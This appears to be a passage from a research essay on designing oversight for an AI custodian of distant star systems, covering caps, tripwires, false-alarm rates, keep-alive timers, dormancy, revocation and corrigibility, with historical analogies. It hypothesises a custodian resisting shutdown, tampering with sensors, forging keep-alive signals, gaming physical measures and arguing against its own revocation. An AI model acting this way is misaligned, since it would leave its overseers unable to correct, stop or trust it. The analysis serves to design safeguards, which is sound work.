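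Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a fortification. King notes that the mandate didn't define the word. Japan broke the rule from about 1934 if a bombproof hangar counts, or from about 1938 if the test is a military airfield. *Japanese Defenses in the Marshalls*, part of the US Army's official history, states with confidence only that Japan was fortifying the islands as fast as it could from 1940, and it dates the gun positions to 1941. The same argument would arise over the word "weapon" in a custodian's mandate unless the mandate specified things an inspector could measure, such as the thickness of a wall or the output of a laser.

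Japan also disguised some of the work. According to the Army history, a naval captain later testified that the programme was for "cultural and industrial facilities", including runways, radio stations and lighthouses. In 1940 the navy set aside more than 4.6 million yen, about a million dollars, for lighthouses. The items approved under this budget included barracks, ammunition stores and command posts, but no towers, searchlights or foghorns.

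Inspection was weak throughout. Japan sent the League annual reports, even after it left the League. Kobayashi describes them as full of statistics, detailed enough to show that police detained far more islanders for drunkenness than for theft. But a trustee that chooses which statistics to report can leave out military facilities, such as a torpedo workshop. The League's Permanent Mandates Commission could also question Japan's delegate in Geneva. In the mid-1930s it did so for five hours, according to the United Press Association's *Japan Fortifying Pacific Isles*, but did not learn why foreign destroyers could not enter the newly enlarged harbours at Saipan and Palau.

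Outsiders rarely got a closer look. King explains that Japan agreed in 1922 to admit American commercial ships, but its complicated port rules kept foreign shipping out in practice. Some visitors toured the islands with official permission and reported no fortifications. They may have been right at the time, since a runway or a deep harbour looks much the same whether it is meant for trade or war.

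The League could not enforce the ban, even when its members were suspicious. Japan argued that the victorious Allies, rather than the League, had given it the islands, and that holding a mandate did not require League membership. Kobayashi finds that the League neither revoked the mandate nor formally approved Japan's keeping it, partly because examining the rules more closely might have cast doubt on the British and French mandates too. South Africa later kept its mandate in defiance of the United Nations, the League's successor. A custodian's beneficiaries could likewise be able to object to the custodian but unable to remove it.

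The comparison has limits. Japan was an empire with its own ambitions, and a cap on arms in the islands did not limit its shipyards and army elsewhere. A custodian would have all its industry in the system it guards, so a cap there would cover everything it owned. Its designers could also install sensors before launch, whereas the League had to ask Japan for information.

The most useful warning may be that civilian or lightly armed sites can quickly become bases. The Army history reports that Mille, an atoll in the Marshalls, went from a lookout station to a major base in about 18 months during the war. The designers of a custodian 4.3 light years away should therefore limit its tools and stocks so that rearming would take more than nine years, which would give an order to stop time to arrive. They have a better chance of preventing rearmament than the League had, because Japan could supply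 Mille with men and guns, while a custodian would have only what it carried or could make.

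## Choosing tripwires and setting their thresholds

A cap on the custodian does little unless exceeding it triggers a response. People at home would learn of the excess years later, so designers need tripwires that act on the spot. A usable tripwire measures a physical quantity, has a threshold low enough that the response will still work, relies on a sensor that the custodian does not run, and sets off a response that the designers fixed before launch. If any of these is missing, the outcome depends on someone's judgement, which at another star is usually the custodian's.

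The thresholds and calculations below are illustrations, and the satellites, probes and rockets are analogies.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold has to be above the normal range of readings and below the point of no return, where the planned response can no longer stop the custodian. Suppose the mandate caps a station at one gigawatt, and a heat sensor's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, a station running exactly at its cap will appear to exceed 1.15 gigawatts about once in 1,000 readings, and 1.3 gigawatts about once in a billion. Real instruments produce extreme readings more often than a bell curve predicts, so a cautious designer would set the threshold further above the cap.

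The upper limit depends on how fast the industry grows and how long the response takes. Suppose the response would fail against an industry of more than four gigawatts. An industry that doubles every year grows from 1.3 gigawatts to four in about 1.6 years, and the sensors have to confirm the violation and shut the industry down within that time. If it doubles every ten years, the same growth takes about 16 years, which is long enough to consult people 4.3 light years away.

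Nobody can recall a fast probe once it has launched, so a tripwire that detects the launch is too late. The tripwire has to respond to preparations for a launch, such as building a launch track or a mirror larger than the mandate allows.

### What to measure

The table lists six candidate tripwires. A *successor* is any copy, replacement or new AI system that the custodian builds. A *keep-alive signal* is a periodic authenticated message, and a system that doesn't receive it stops or changes mode.

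| Tripwire | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copies: more slow assemblers than the register lists | Replication, whether by fault or by choice | An assembler hidden in an ordinary workshop; a station that grows without copying itself |
| Waste heat: output well above the power cap | Growth in almost any industry | Energy that the station stores or beams away; gains in efficiency |
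| Launches: too much stored energy, too long a track, too large a mirror | Preparations for a fast probe | A slow probe that leaves on an ordinary tug |
| New AI systems: more working processors than the inventory lists | A successor on new hardware | A successor on the old hardware |
| Loss of contact: no valid keep-alive signal for a set time | A dead receiver, jamming, or the end of the civilisation that sent the custodian | A custodian that receives every message and disobeys |
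| Damage to sensors: a broken seal or a missing reading | Attempts to blind the other tripwires | False readings fed to an intact sensor |

Ellery's offspring counter is already a tripwire on copies, since it disables a machine that starts building a third offspring. Copies are the easiest quantity to set a threshold for, because a count is not noisy like a heat reading, and a single assembler over the limit is enough to trigger the tripwire.

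New AI systems are the hardest to detect. A successor running on old processors gives off the same heat as any other program, so sensors can count the processors but can't identify the programs running on them. A tripwire based on processor count therefore offers only rough protection against a custodian that replaces itself with a less obedient system.

Sensor damage is last in the table but is an important tripwire, because all the others depend on the sensors. Forethought's nightwatchman must detect only a few things, including superweapons, launches to other stars, and attempts to stop it from monitoring. Settlers might disable the sensors in that design, but in an empty system the custodian is the one that could.

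### Why intentions make poor triggers

Designers fear that the custodian will decide to keep the territory, but no heat sensor or seal can register that decision. Detecting it would require interpreting the custodian's plans, which is the kind of fresh judgement a tripwire is supposed to avoid. Tools that read an AI's internal computations might help before launch, when people can compare the results with its behaviour. They would be harder to trust after the custodian had replaced its own processors several times.

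Intentions would also be the wrong trigger for two of the three routes to rule, because a custodian may mean no harm when it builds one sensible factory after another or when it waits for owners who never come.

Physical measures have a different weakness, which economists call Goodhart's law. They can become misleading once a custodian has a reason to optimise around them, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Heat output, for example, is a good guide to the size of an industry only while efficiency stays the same, and a custodian that has to keep its heat below one gigawatt and do its job well will look for ways to do more with each watt. If every century it halves the energy needed to make a tonne of metal, then after 500 years it can make 32 times as much metal with no change in the heat reading.

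One remedy is to lower the threshold on a fixed schedule, which would offset some of the gain. Another is to measure several physically linked quantities, such as power generated, heat shed and energy stored, so that a custodian would have to falsify more than one figure to keep them consistent. Designers could also tell the custodian its cap but not the exact level of the tripwire. If it did not know whether the tripwire was set at 1.3 gigawatts or 1.6, it would have less reason to gradually approach that level, at least until it found a way to examine the sensor.

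### Sensors that the custodian does not run

Rockets provide a working example of a separate watcher. Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes a NASA prototype that automates the decision whether to destroy a rocket in flight, which a person on the ground otherwise makes. The self-contained unit is mounted on the rocket but independent of it. The US government owns the unit, and range safety officials set its rules. It compares readings from redundant navigation sensors with the stored flight plan and permitted deviations.

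This meets all the conditions for a usable tripwire. Position and speed are physical quantities, the limits can leave time to act before the rocket reaches a populated area, the rocket's builder does not write the rules, and nobody has to decide anything during the flight. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) reports that similar systems are gradually replacing ground staff and equipment, and that NASA has to supplement the usual requirements, which exist to protect the public, when people are on board. A custodian's designers would face the same problem once settlers relied on the station for power or air. A shutdown that was harmless in an empty system could then kill people, so the mandate would have to change some of the responses when settlers arrived.

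The comparison fails when it comes to tampering. A rocket's powered flight lasts minutes, engineers can test the safety unit on the ground before launch, and the rocket has no means of opening it. A custodian would share a star system with the sensors monitoring it for centuries. Designers could put the sensors on small, sealed spacecraft with their own orbits and power, and no link through which the custodian could reprogram them. That would make tampering slower and easier to notice, but the custodian could still tamper with the sensors by sending a tug.

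### The arithmetic of false alarms

Sensors that check every day for centuries will sometimes be wrong. If 100,000 stations each check a tripwire once a day for 1,000 years, they make about 3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> checks. At one false alarm per billion checks, that produces about 37 needless shutdowns. Each shutdown leaves a system unguarded for a while, but 37 among 100,000 stations seems bearable.

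A single sensor is unlikely to be that reliable, so designers would probably use several and require a majority to agree. Suppose each of five sensors independently reports a false violation once in 1,000 checks, and the tripwire acts only if at least three agree. Five sensors form ten different trios, and the chance that all three sensors in a given trio are wrong on the same check is (1/1,000)<sup>3</sup>. The rate of false alarms is therefore about 10 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> checks.

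This holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose 1% of each sensor's errors have a cause that makes all five err at once, such as a stellar flare or a bug in shared software. These errors alone cause false alarms at a rate of 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 10<sup>5</sup>, which is 1,000 times the rate with independent errors. The table also shows the totals for a fleet of 300, the number suggested earlier for the nearest stars.

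| Tripwire | False alarms per check | 100,000 stations, 1,000 years | 300 stations, 1,000 years | Average gap at one station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10<sup>3</sup> | about 37 million | about 110,000 | 2.7 years |
| Three of five, 1% shared errors | 1 in 10<sup>5</sup> | about 370,000 | about 1,100 | 270 years |
| Three of five, independent errors | 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> | about 370 | about 1 | 270,000 years |
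| Target of one in a billion | 1 in 10<sup>9</sup> | about 37 | probably none | 2.7 million years |

More sensors of the same kind would hardly help. Requiring five votes out of nine would cut independent false alarms to about one in 8 trillion checks, but false alarms with a common cause would still occur once in 100,000. Reducing that rate to 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> would require that no more than one error in 100,000 have a common cause. It makes more sense to use different kinds of instrument, with software from different teams. Forethought notes that variety raises the chance that one design is flawed, but this matters less in a vote, because four sound sensors can outvote a flawed one.

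Designers could also require an alarm to last 30 days before it counts. An industry that doubled every year would grow by only 6% in that time, and many faults would clear. But the delay would be useless against a launch and would not filter out a fault that lasted for months.

Voting also has a drawback, because a custodian could prevent every alarm by silencing three of the five sensors. Counting a missing reading as a vote for the alarm would fix this, but ordinary wear would then eventually trip the alarm. If sensors fail at random after 100 years on average, the third of five will fail after about 78 years on average. Failed sensors must be replaced, and only the custodian is there to do it, unless sealed spares switch themselves on. Keeping five sensors running for 1,000 years, at 100 years each, would take about 50 units, plus more for safety.

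A rival could also cause false alarms on purpose. If blinding a few sensors makes the whole station go dormant, a rival can disable the station more easily that way than by fighting it. The response to a damaged sensor should therefore probably be mild, such as halting construction while the telescopes keep working.

### Galaxy 15

Galaxy 15, an Intelsat television satellite, stopped obeying commands in April 2010. It kept its transmitters on and drifted along the crowded geostationary orbit, rebroadcasting whatever signals it picked up. Weeden (2011), in *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident*, likens it to an open microphone. Other satellites made 15 manoeuvres to limit the interference, and on 6 December Galaxy 15 briefly interrupted a data feed to the US National Weather Service.

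A trigger that depends on a long chain of physical events may work and still be hard to schedule. Engineers expected the Galaxy 15 satellite to reset itself after the spinning wheels that kept it pointed at Earth had built up as much momentum as they could absorb. The satellite would then turn away, its battery would drain, and its electronics would restart. Clark (2010), in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15*, reports that they expected this in August, but it happened on 23 December. Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites' broadcasting ability* (2010) attributes the delay to time in Earth's shadow, which slowed the build-up of momentum. Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* says the command unit reset "as it was designed to do".

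Intelsat traced the failure to an electrostatic discharge that corrupted the satellite's software. According to Space News' *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* (2011), the company then prepared new software that would turn off the communications equipment after 21 days without specific commands from the ground.

Intelsat lost control of the satellite again in August 2022, which put the timer to the test. The company concluded that space weather had probably locked up both of the electronics units that handle commands, as Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022) reports. This is a shared error of the kind in the calculation above, so having a second unit didn't help. In a filing quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022), Intelsat told regulators that the equipment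 would shut itself off if no command arrived by 31 August. It stopped transmitting on that date. Seradata's *Galaxy 15 satellite spirals out of Intelsat's control* treats this as the automatic shutdown, although Intelsat claimed to have "muted" the equipment. Either way, the uncontrolled broadcasting lasted about three weeks, compared with nearly nine months the first time.

The deadline was 21 days after the first loss of contact on 10 August, even though Intelsat regained control for about a day on 14 August. Apparently nothing it sent that day restarted the countdown. A custodian's designers would have to specify exactly which messages restart it, because a mistake could shut down a station that was in regular contact with home.

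Galaxy 15 ran four months longer than its engineers predicted, even though nothing on board was trying to prevent a reset. A custodian that wanted to avoid a reset could keep its battery charged. Its timer would need a separate clock and a switch that the custodian could not reach, and even then much would depend on whether the custodian had any motive to interfere.

### Timers on the Voyager probes

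NASA's two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, carry the best-documented timers on distant machines. Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, by NASA's calculation, so a message and its reply now take two days. Each probe has a command-loss timer that restarts whenever a valid command arrives. *Voyager Interstellar Mission* (Matsumoto, 2016) gives the timer's length as six weeks. Controllers try to send a reset every week, usually without checking that it has arrived.

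If the timer runs out, the probe's software treats its receiving equipment as failed. Ludwig and Taylor explain in *Voyager Telecommunications* that it then switches between spare units until a command gets through. If four rounds fail, it starts a backup mission, in which the probe keeps collecting and transmitting scientific data until it stops working. The schedule in *Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition* puts the last changes nearly seven months after the last command. As of 2016, neither probe had needed the backup mission.

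Voyager's automatic protections have mostly worked well, but their record includes some warnings. In April 1978, software on Voyager 2 switched from the main receiver to the backup, which turned out to have a failed capacitor. Controllers switched back, but then the main receiver failed too, leaving the probe unable to take commands. Seven days later the software returned to the damaged backup, and engineers have used it ever since, with special procedures. The automatic switch saved the mission, but only because the faulty backup still worked well enough. Designers would have to test the equipment that a response relies on as well as the trigger.

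In 2023 a wrong command cut contact with Voyager 2. According to the Associated Press' *NASA listens for Voyager 2 spacecraft after wrong command cuts contact* (2023), the fallback was an automatic reset already scheduled for that October. A reset on a fixed date happens even if no sensor detects a problem.

A protective trigger can also cause a loss of contact. NASA lost contact with Voyager 1 in October 2024, and engineers suspected that the probe's fault protection had turned off its main transmitter. Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA* reports that they found the probe using a much fainter transmitter, idle since 1981. On a custodian, one tripwire could set off another by cutting off contact. If a heat alarm shut down the transmitter, people at home might take the silence for rebellion and stop sending the keep-alive signal.

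Voyager's engineers lengthened several timers as the probes got farther away and the staff shrank. One that turns a probe towards the Sun went from two days to 30. They also changed a response that used to stop the probe's activities and wait for instructions, so that it would restart some critical functions by itself. The new response was first needed in 2014, nearly 20 years after they installed it, and it worked. Voyager's engineers wanted a probe that could carry on without them. A custodian's designers would often want one that stops and waits for instructions, so the timer is a better model for them than the automatic restart.

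The model also assumes a machine that cannot plan around its trigger, which is true of Voyager's command computer, with its 8K of memory. An AI custodian might forge its own keep-alive signals. Designers could prevent that with digital signatures, which let a station check a message without holding the key needed to write one. But the custodian could still slow the clock or replace the part that checks the signatures.

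Ludwig and Taylor note that a mistake on the ground can also trip the timer, if nobody sends the reset. This makes it hard to set the length of a custodian's timer. Weekly signals still arrive weekly, even if they are 4.3 years old. But if the station's receiver fails, a timer shorter than the 8.6-year round trip would run out before people at home could help. A longer one would leave time for the 390-fold growth calculated earlier.

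Two timers could cover both risks. After a few months of silence, the custodian would have to stop building but could keep watching and making repairs. It would enter *dormancy* only after enough time had passed for a full exchange of messages, plus some years' margin. Dormancy is a reversible state in which the custodian stops building and acting but others can still wake it. At 100 light years, the second timer would have to run for more than 200 years, so nearly all the protection would have to come from the first.

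## Shutdown, dormancy and handover

When a custodian sets off a tripwire, the response can range from sending a message home to blowing up a factory. Nobody has published a scale of responses for custodians, so the one below is inferred from the task.

| Response | What it protects | What it costs | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the reading home | People's chance to decide for themselves | Very little, though rivals may overhear | There is nothing to reverse |
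| Stop growing | Everyone, from an industry too large to overrule | Defences and major repairs fall behind | Yes, with a code from home |
| Go dormant | Beneficiaries, from almost anything the custodian might do | The system lies open until someone wakes the station | Yes, if the receiver still works |
| Give way to a standby custodian | The territory, from the first custodian and from rivals | A second station, and perhaps a fight | Yes, if the first station is intact |
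| Destroy key equipment | Other star systems, from launches and copies | The beneficiaries inherit less | No, or only over centuries |

Spacecraft engineers use a similar scale. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide from its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, recommends working up from mild responses to severe ones. If one bad sensor could trigger a severe response by mistake, the guide requires several independent, simultaneous detections. After a serious fault, the spacecraft turns off everything inessential and waits, giving receiving commands priority over sending data. A dormant custodian should have the same priorities, because nobody can wake it if its receiver isn't working.

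The guide also says that a spacecraft should not restart an activity on its own after a fault response has cancelled it. Similarly, a custodian that had stopped building would need a code from home to begin again. But the guide makes an exception for critical events such as entering orbit, which the spacecraft must finish first, even at some risk to itself. A custodian might need a similar exception if it were steering an asteroid when the alarm went off. It could abuse the exception by always keeping a critical event under way, so the mandate should list these events and limit how long each may take. NASA does not require this kind of fault protection to guard against sabotage, but sabotage by the custodian itself is the designers' main worry.

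Gradual escalation is also too slow for some violations. A nearly finished launch track, for example, should be destroyed at once. But destruction is a poor response to an unreliable alarm. In the earlier example, five sensors with a few shared errors gave one false alarm about every 270 years at each station. If each alarm triggered the destruction of the workshop, a custodian would lose it three or four times in 1,000 years.

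Handing over to a standby avoids leaving the territory empty, provided the standby works. Voyager 1's engineers once had to switch to backup equipment that nobody had tested since 1980. According to NASA, they made the switch temporary and programmed the probe to return to the original equipment automatically. That was sensible for a faulty part, but it would be a mistake with a custodian that had exceeded its limits, because control would return to the machine that set off the alarm. If the standby failed, both should go dormant. Two custodians could also swap roles every 50 years, which would test the switch regularly and limit how long either was in charge, but custodians that often swap roles may learn to cooperate to get around their limits.

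### The vacancy problem

A shutdown leaves the territory open to whoever is nearest, so a rival that cannot defeat a custodian may try to trigger its shutdown. The rival could blind the custodian's sensors, jam its messages from home, or warm its radiators with a laser until it seemed to be using more power than its cap allows.

The rival's gain depends on how long the station stays dormant. If the station is 4.3 light years from home, the news of the shutdown and the order to wake together take 8.6 years to travel. The 30-gram seed from the earlier example would then still be small enough for the station to remove. At 100 light years, the order to wake would arrive after 200 years, long after the seed had outgrown the station.

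Full dormancy therefore suits nearby stations better than distant ones. Farther out, designers could let a standby take over, or shut down one of several custodians while the others kept watch. They could also leave a sentry, a separate machine with telescopes and a fixed stock of short-range weapons but no workshop and little intelligence. The sentry would be bad at telling beneficiaries from invaders, so it would have to rely on codes.

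The custodian can also use the vacancy problem as an excuse. It can always claim that a rival is waiting and that now is the wrong time to shut it down, and people at home will find that hard to check. This is another reason to make the response automatic.

Western Sahara offers a loose analogy. On 26 February 1976, Spain told the UN that it had ended its presence there and considered itself free of further responsibility, as TRANSCEND's *The United Nations and Decolonization* recounts. Morocco and Mauritania had already moved in, and in 1990 the UN General Assembly was still treating the territory as a question of decolonisation. A custodian that simply left would protect its beneficiaries no better than Spain did.

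### A satellite that came back

A machine that has stopped working may start again. AMSAT-OSCAR 7, a small satellite that radio amateurs built and launched in 1974, fell silent in 1981 when its batteries failed. On 21 June 2002, an amateur named Pat Gowen picked up its beacon. According to AMSAT-UK's *10th Anniversary of OSCAR 7's Return To Life* (2012), the batteries had probably short-circuited in 1981 and by 2002 had failed in a different way that broke the circuit, so the solar panels could power the satellite again. It has worked in sunlight ever since, and AMSAT (2024), the organisation behind it, reports that hundreds of radio operators still use it.

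A designed reset can also revive a silent spacecraft. NASA's IMAGE satellite stopped transmitting at the end of 2005, and an amateur in Canada heard it again in 2018. American Scientist's *Satellite Lost and Found* reports that it had a built-in reset for a drained battery, probably triggered by a period without sunlight.

To shut down a custodian permanently, designers would have to remove its power sources as well as switch it off. They also couldn't treat silence as proof that it had stopped. *Happy 45th Birthday, AMSAT-OSCAR 7* (2019), from ARRL, the US amateur radio association, mentions a report that Poland's Solidarity movement used the satellite to pass messages in 1982, when people thought it was dead. Likewise, a rival might discover that a custodian was still working before its beneficiaries did.

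AMSAT-OSCAR 7 also came back with a receiving frequency that was no longer authorised for use in space, because international regulations had changed while the amateurs were building it. ARRL's *AMSAT-OSCAR 7 returns to life* (2002) warned that transmitting to it on that frequency might be illegal. A custodian that woke after 300 years could do far more harm by enforcing a mandate that people had long since replaced. It should therefore wake with permission only to listen and report until it receives a current mandate.

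### Keep-alive signals and revocation

If a mandate depends on a keep-alive signal, custody ends when people at home stop sending it. The alternative is a mandate that runs until someone revokes it.

If a custodian's mandate lapses without a keep-alive signal, a custodian trying to stay in power has to keep its receiver working. Jamming the signal only ends its custody sooner. If the mandate instead runs until revoked, such a custodian is better off with a broken receiver, and anyone who wants to keep it in power can jam the revocation order.

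The signal's drawback is that custody may end just when the senders are weakest. A war, a lost key or a bankrupt transmitter operator could shut down every custodian that relied on the same source, and rivals who survived the war would find the systems unguarded. Unlike Voyager's timers, which only have to protect a spacecraft, a custodian's timers would also have to protect the territory.

One compromise extends the earlier idea of two timers, under which the custodian first loses the power to build. After a long silence, it could also lose the power to use force, but continue to observe, keep records and answer authenticated messages indefinitely. This would make it a weak guard, but if nobody has sent a signal for centuries, there may be no beneficiaries left.

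### Orders across 100 light years

Suppose people at home order a probe to end its custody of a star system 100 light years away, and a court later finds that the order was a mistake.

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | People at home send an order to hand over the territory |
| 10 | The court sends a cancellation |
| 100 | The order reaches the station, and the custodian sends an acknowledgement or an objection |
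| 110 | The cancellation reaches the station |
| 200 | The acknowledgement or objection reaches home |
| 201 | The court sends a ruling on any objection |
| 301 | The ruling reaches the station |

If objecting suspended an order, the custodian could delay complying by about 200 years with each objection. It should therefore obey first and object afterwards, at least when people can reverse what it has done.

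Irreversible orders need a waiting period, but for a station 100 light-years away it can be much shorter than the 200 years a signal takes to make the round trip. A cancellation sent ten years after an order also arrives ten years after it, so if the station waited 50 years before carrying out the order, people at home would have 50 years to change their minds, whatever the distance. Withholding the keep-alive signal is no faster than sending an order, because signals already sent would keep arriving for 100 years.

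The same reasoning applies to a ship carrying the beneficiaries. At half the speed of light, it would take 200 years to arrive, so its documents would be at least 200 years old. But messages would overtake it, so people at home could withdraw its claim during the first 100 years of the voyage and the news would reach the station before the ship did.

### Who may claim

A mandate that names countries as beneficiaries may be out of date by the time anyone arrives. Naming a procedure would be safer. For example, a claimant might need a certificate signed by five of nine bodies, such as courts, parliaments and scientific academies in different places. The custodian would check the signatures without judging whether the claimant deserved the territory. This would limit its power to choose the owner, although it would still control the equipment that checks the signatures.

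Requiring more signatures makes it harder for one faction to seize the territory but more likely that lost keys will block every claim. Suppose that during custody each body has a 20% chance of falling under the same faction's control and a separate 20% chance of losing its key. If the bodies' outcomes are independent of one another, the odds are as follows.

| Signatures needed out of nine | Chance that one faction can sign alone | Chance that too few keys remain |
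|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |

These figures are illustrative and probably too optimistic, since a single empire or war could affect most of the bodies at once. But they are some reason to set different thresholds for different acts. Three signatures might be enough to stop construction, five to order dormancy or a handover, and seven to raise a cap.

The bodies would also have to replace their keys, because they will lose some and mathematicians may eventually break the signature scheme. Old keys could sign new ones, and five bodies could vouch for another that had lost its key. A faction that controlled five bodies could misuse this rule to replace two more keys and reach the seven it needed to raise a cap. If the custodian accepted only one replacement every 25 years, with the first after a 25-year wait, the faction would take 50 years to do this,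 giving the other bodies time to object.

Requiring a majority also helps with rival claimants. Two of them cannot each have five of nine signatures unless at least one body signed for both. The custodian could disregard the signatures of any body that did so, and keep holding the territory if neither claimant still had five valid signatures. It should not choose between them on merit. If refugees arrive without a certificate, the custodian could let them live in the system without giving them its equipment or the right to the rest of the territory.

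### A fixed end date

An end date would keep a custodian from ruling by default, because its authority would run out even if nobody came to take over. Forethought similarly recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them. It finds this especially attractive for questions whose right answer nobody yet knows, such as how to use space resources.

Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. One exchange of messages with a station 100 light years away would take 200 years, or about ten such terms. A renewal would have to leave home 100 years before the end date, when the latest report from the station would already be 100 years old.

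Intelsat, which later operated Galaxy 15, is a more encouraging example. It began as a multinational project under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the new agreements took effect four years after that. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An end date might also make rivals more willing to tolerate a custodian they did not design.

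Forethought suggests that a term could also run in "subjective" time, ending after a certain amount of computation. This would work badly for a custodian, which could extend its term by computing less. A sealed instrument that counted a planet's orbits would be harder to slow down.

Forethought's nightwatchmen would switch off when a condition is met rather than on a set date, ideally once the galaxies have lost all contact with one another. Forethought argues that most lives might come after that, so only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. It concedes that switching off would not prevent suffering within a galaxy. A custodian needs to leave much earlier, and it could never leave if it had to wait for the Milky Way to drift away from its nearest neighbours.

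Publishing the date when custody ends lets rivals time their ships to arrive at that moment, which would restart the race the custodian was there to prevent. People at home should therefore choose an owner or renew the mandate well before any ship would have to leave to arrive by that date.

If they do neither and nobody comes, the custodian needs a default. Carrying on would make the date meaningless, but shutting down and leaving everything in place would give the first arrival a working base. The least bad default is probably for the custodian to destroy its weapons, launchers and slow assemblers and leave a beacon and an archive, though the first arrival would still get the territory.

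### South West Africa

South Africa's rule over South West Africa, now Namibia, shows how long a trustee can stay after losing its legal authority. South Africa received the former German colony as a League of Nations mandate in 1920. After the League dissolved in 1946, the UN proposed to supervise the mandate no more strictly than the League had, but South Africa refused. The General Assembly declared the mandate terminated on 27 October 1966, but South Africa stayed in the territory.

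The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971) found, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa's presence was illegal. South Africa had argued that the League's Covenant gave nobody the power to end a mandate for misconduct, and that any such power would have required South Africa's cooperation. The Court replied that a right to end a treaty for breach exists even if the treaty does not mention it, and that the wrongdoer need not consent. It also held that the mandate's duties continued after the League ended, and that the UN had succeeded the League as supervisor.

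A custodian's mandate should settle these points in advance by naming a new supervisor in case the first disappears and stating that revocation does not require the custodian's agreement. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice, one of the two dissenters, thought that the UN had not validly revoked the mandate, and a superintelligent custodian could presumably make a strong case against its own revocation.

South Africa also proposed a plebiscite in the territory, which it would supervise jointly with the Court. The Court declined because it had found that the mandate had already ended. A custodian's mandate should forbid the equivalent, which would be an offer to help run the vote on its own removal.

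The ruling did not make South Africa leave. The International Court of Justice said the General Assembly lacked the power to ensure a withdrawal and had turned to the Security Council for help. The Court advised UN members to avoid any dealings that implied South Africa's rule was lawful. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, after a long war and a regional peace agreement. That was more than 23 years after the termination and almost 19 years after the opinion. Refusing to recognise an AI custodian would probably achieve even less, because the custodian needs no trade or diplomatic relations.

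The Court made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, so that Namibians would not suffer from the refusal to recognise South Africa's rule. Settlers who relied on a custodian for air or power would need a stronger exception.

### The trusts that ended

UN trusteeships had a much better record. According to the United Nations' *International Trusteeship System*, all 11 territories in the system became independent or joined a neighbouring country. The last was Palau, part of the Pacific islands that Japan had held under a League mandate and the United States later administered. *Palau Compact implementation urged* reports that 68% of voters chose free association with the United States in a plebiscite on 9 November 1993. Palau became independent in 1994. A UN mission had observed the vote, so the result did not rest on the trustee's word alone. A custodian's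 beneficiaries would also need witnesses that the custodian did not control.

Only one of these 11 trusteeships, Somaliland under Italian administration, had a fixed date for independence. The United Nations' *Article 81*, a record of how the UN applied that part of its Charter, describes an attempt in 1946 to set dates for the others. Supporters said administering states usually delayed self-government by claiming people were not ready for it. Opponents replied that nobody could predict when people would be ready, and that any date would have to be so cautious that it might disappoint the inhabitants. A subcommittee rejected a deadline of 1966 for six African territories by 10 votes to 1. The administering states also refused an automatic review after ten years.

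All six territories had become independent or joined a neighbour by 1962, four years before the deadline that the subcommittee rejected. An end date was therefore not essential, but these trustees had reasons to leave that the custodian of an empty star system would lack. The territories' inhabitants were demanding independence, and colonial rule was increasingly unpopular abroad.

A fixed end date can push a reluctant trustee to hand over territory, as it did with Italy in Somaliland. The UN General Assembly's *Question of the disposal of the former Italian colonies* recommended independence ten years after approval of the trusteeship agreement, with a three-country advisory council based in Mogadishu. One Italian governor tried to discredit the main independence party in the hope of extending Italian rule to 30 years. But in 1953 Italy's foreign ministry told its new administrator to respect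 the 1960 deadline. Halfway through the ten years, the territory had made little progress towards self-government, but Somalis took over the administration within the next few years, and it became independent on 1 July 1960.

The UN body that supervised the trusteeships still exists, although it has no territories left. It suspended operations on 1 November 1994 but can meet again at the request of the General Assembly, the Security Council or a majority of its own members, according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council*. A custodian's supervisors should keep a similar body in reserve after a handover, in case a station they thought was dead starts transmitting again.

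## Building an AI that accepts its limits

Most caps and tripwires are vulnerable because the custodian maintains the equipment that enforces them. Over a thousand years it will probably replace most of the station, and an AI that can redesign its equipment could remove a lock by leaving it out of the next version. External limits work much better on an AI that isn't looking for a way around them.

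*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that designers shouldn't count on restraining an AI at all. An AI more intelligent than its makers might get past barriers that looked solid to them, so it seems unwise to build one that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". The paper instead favors building an AI that never has a reason to resist. A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown and does not work against them.

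Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. A custodian can't guard a star system while dormant, so it has a reason to stay awake even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an AI may have many goals, and that respect for people's wishes could outweigh the reason to avoid shutdown. That may be true, but it helps only if the designers get those other goals right.

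### Five conditions for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues consider an AI with a shutdown button and an ordinary goal that may contain mistakes. They look for a way to score outcomes so that an AI seeking the highest score would meet five conditions:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
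4. It builds sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If the reward is too small, the AI will try to keep people away from the shutdown button. If it is too large, the AI will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming, such as firing on a passing ship. The right reward also changes with the AI's prospects, so a figure that was right at launch could be wrong a century later.

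### Utility indifference

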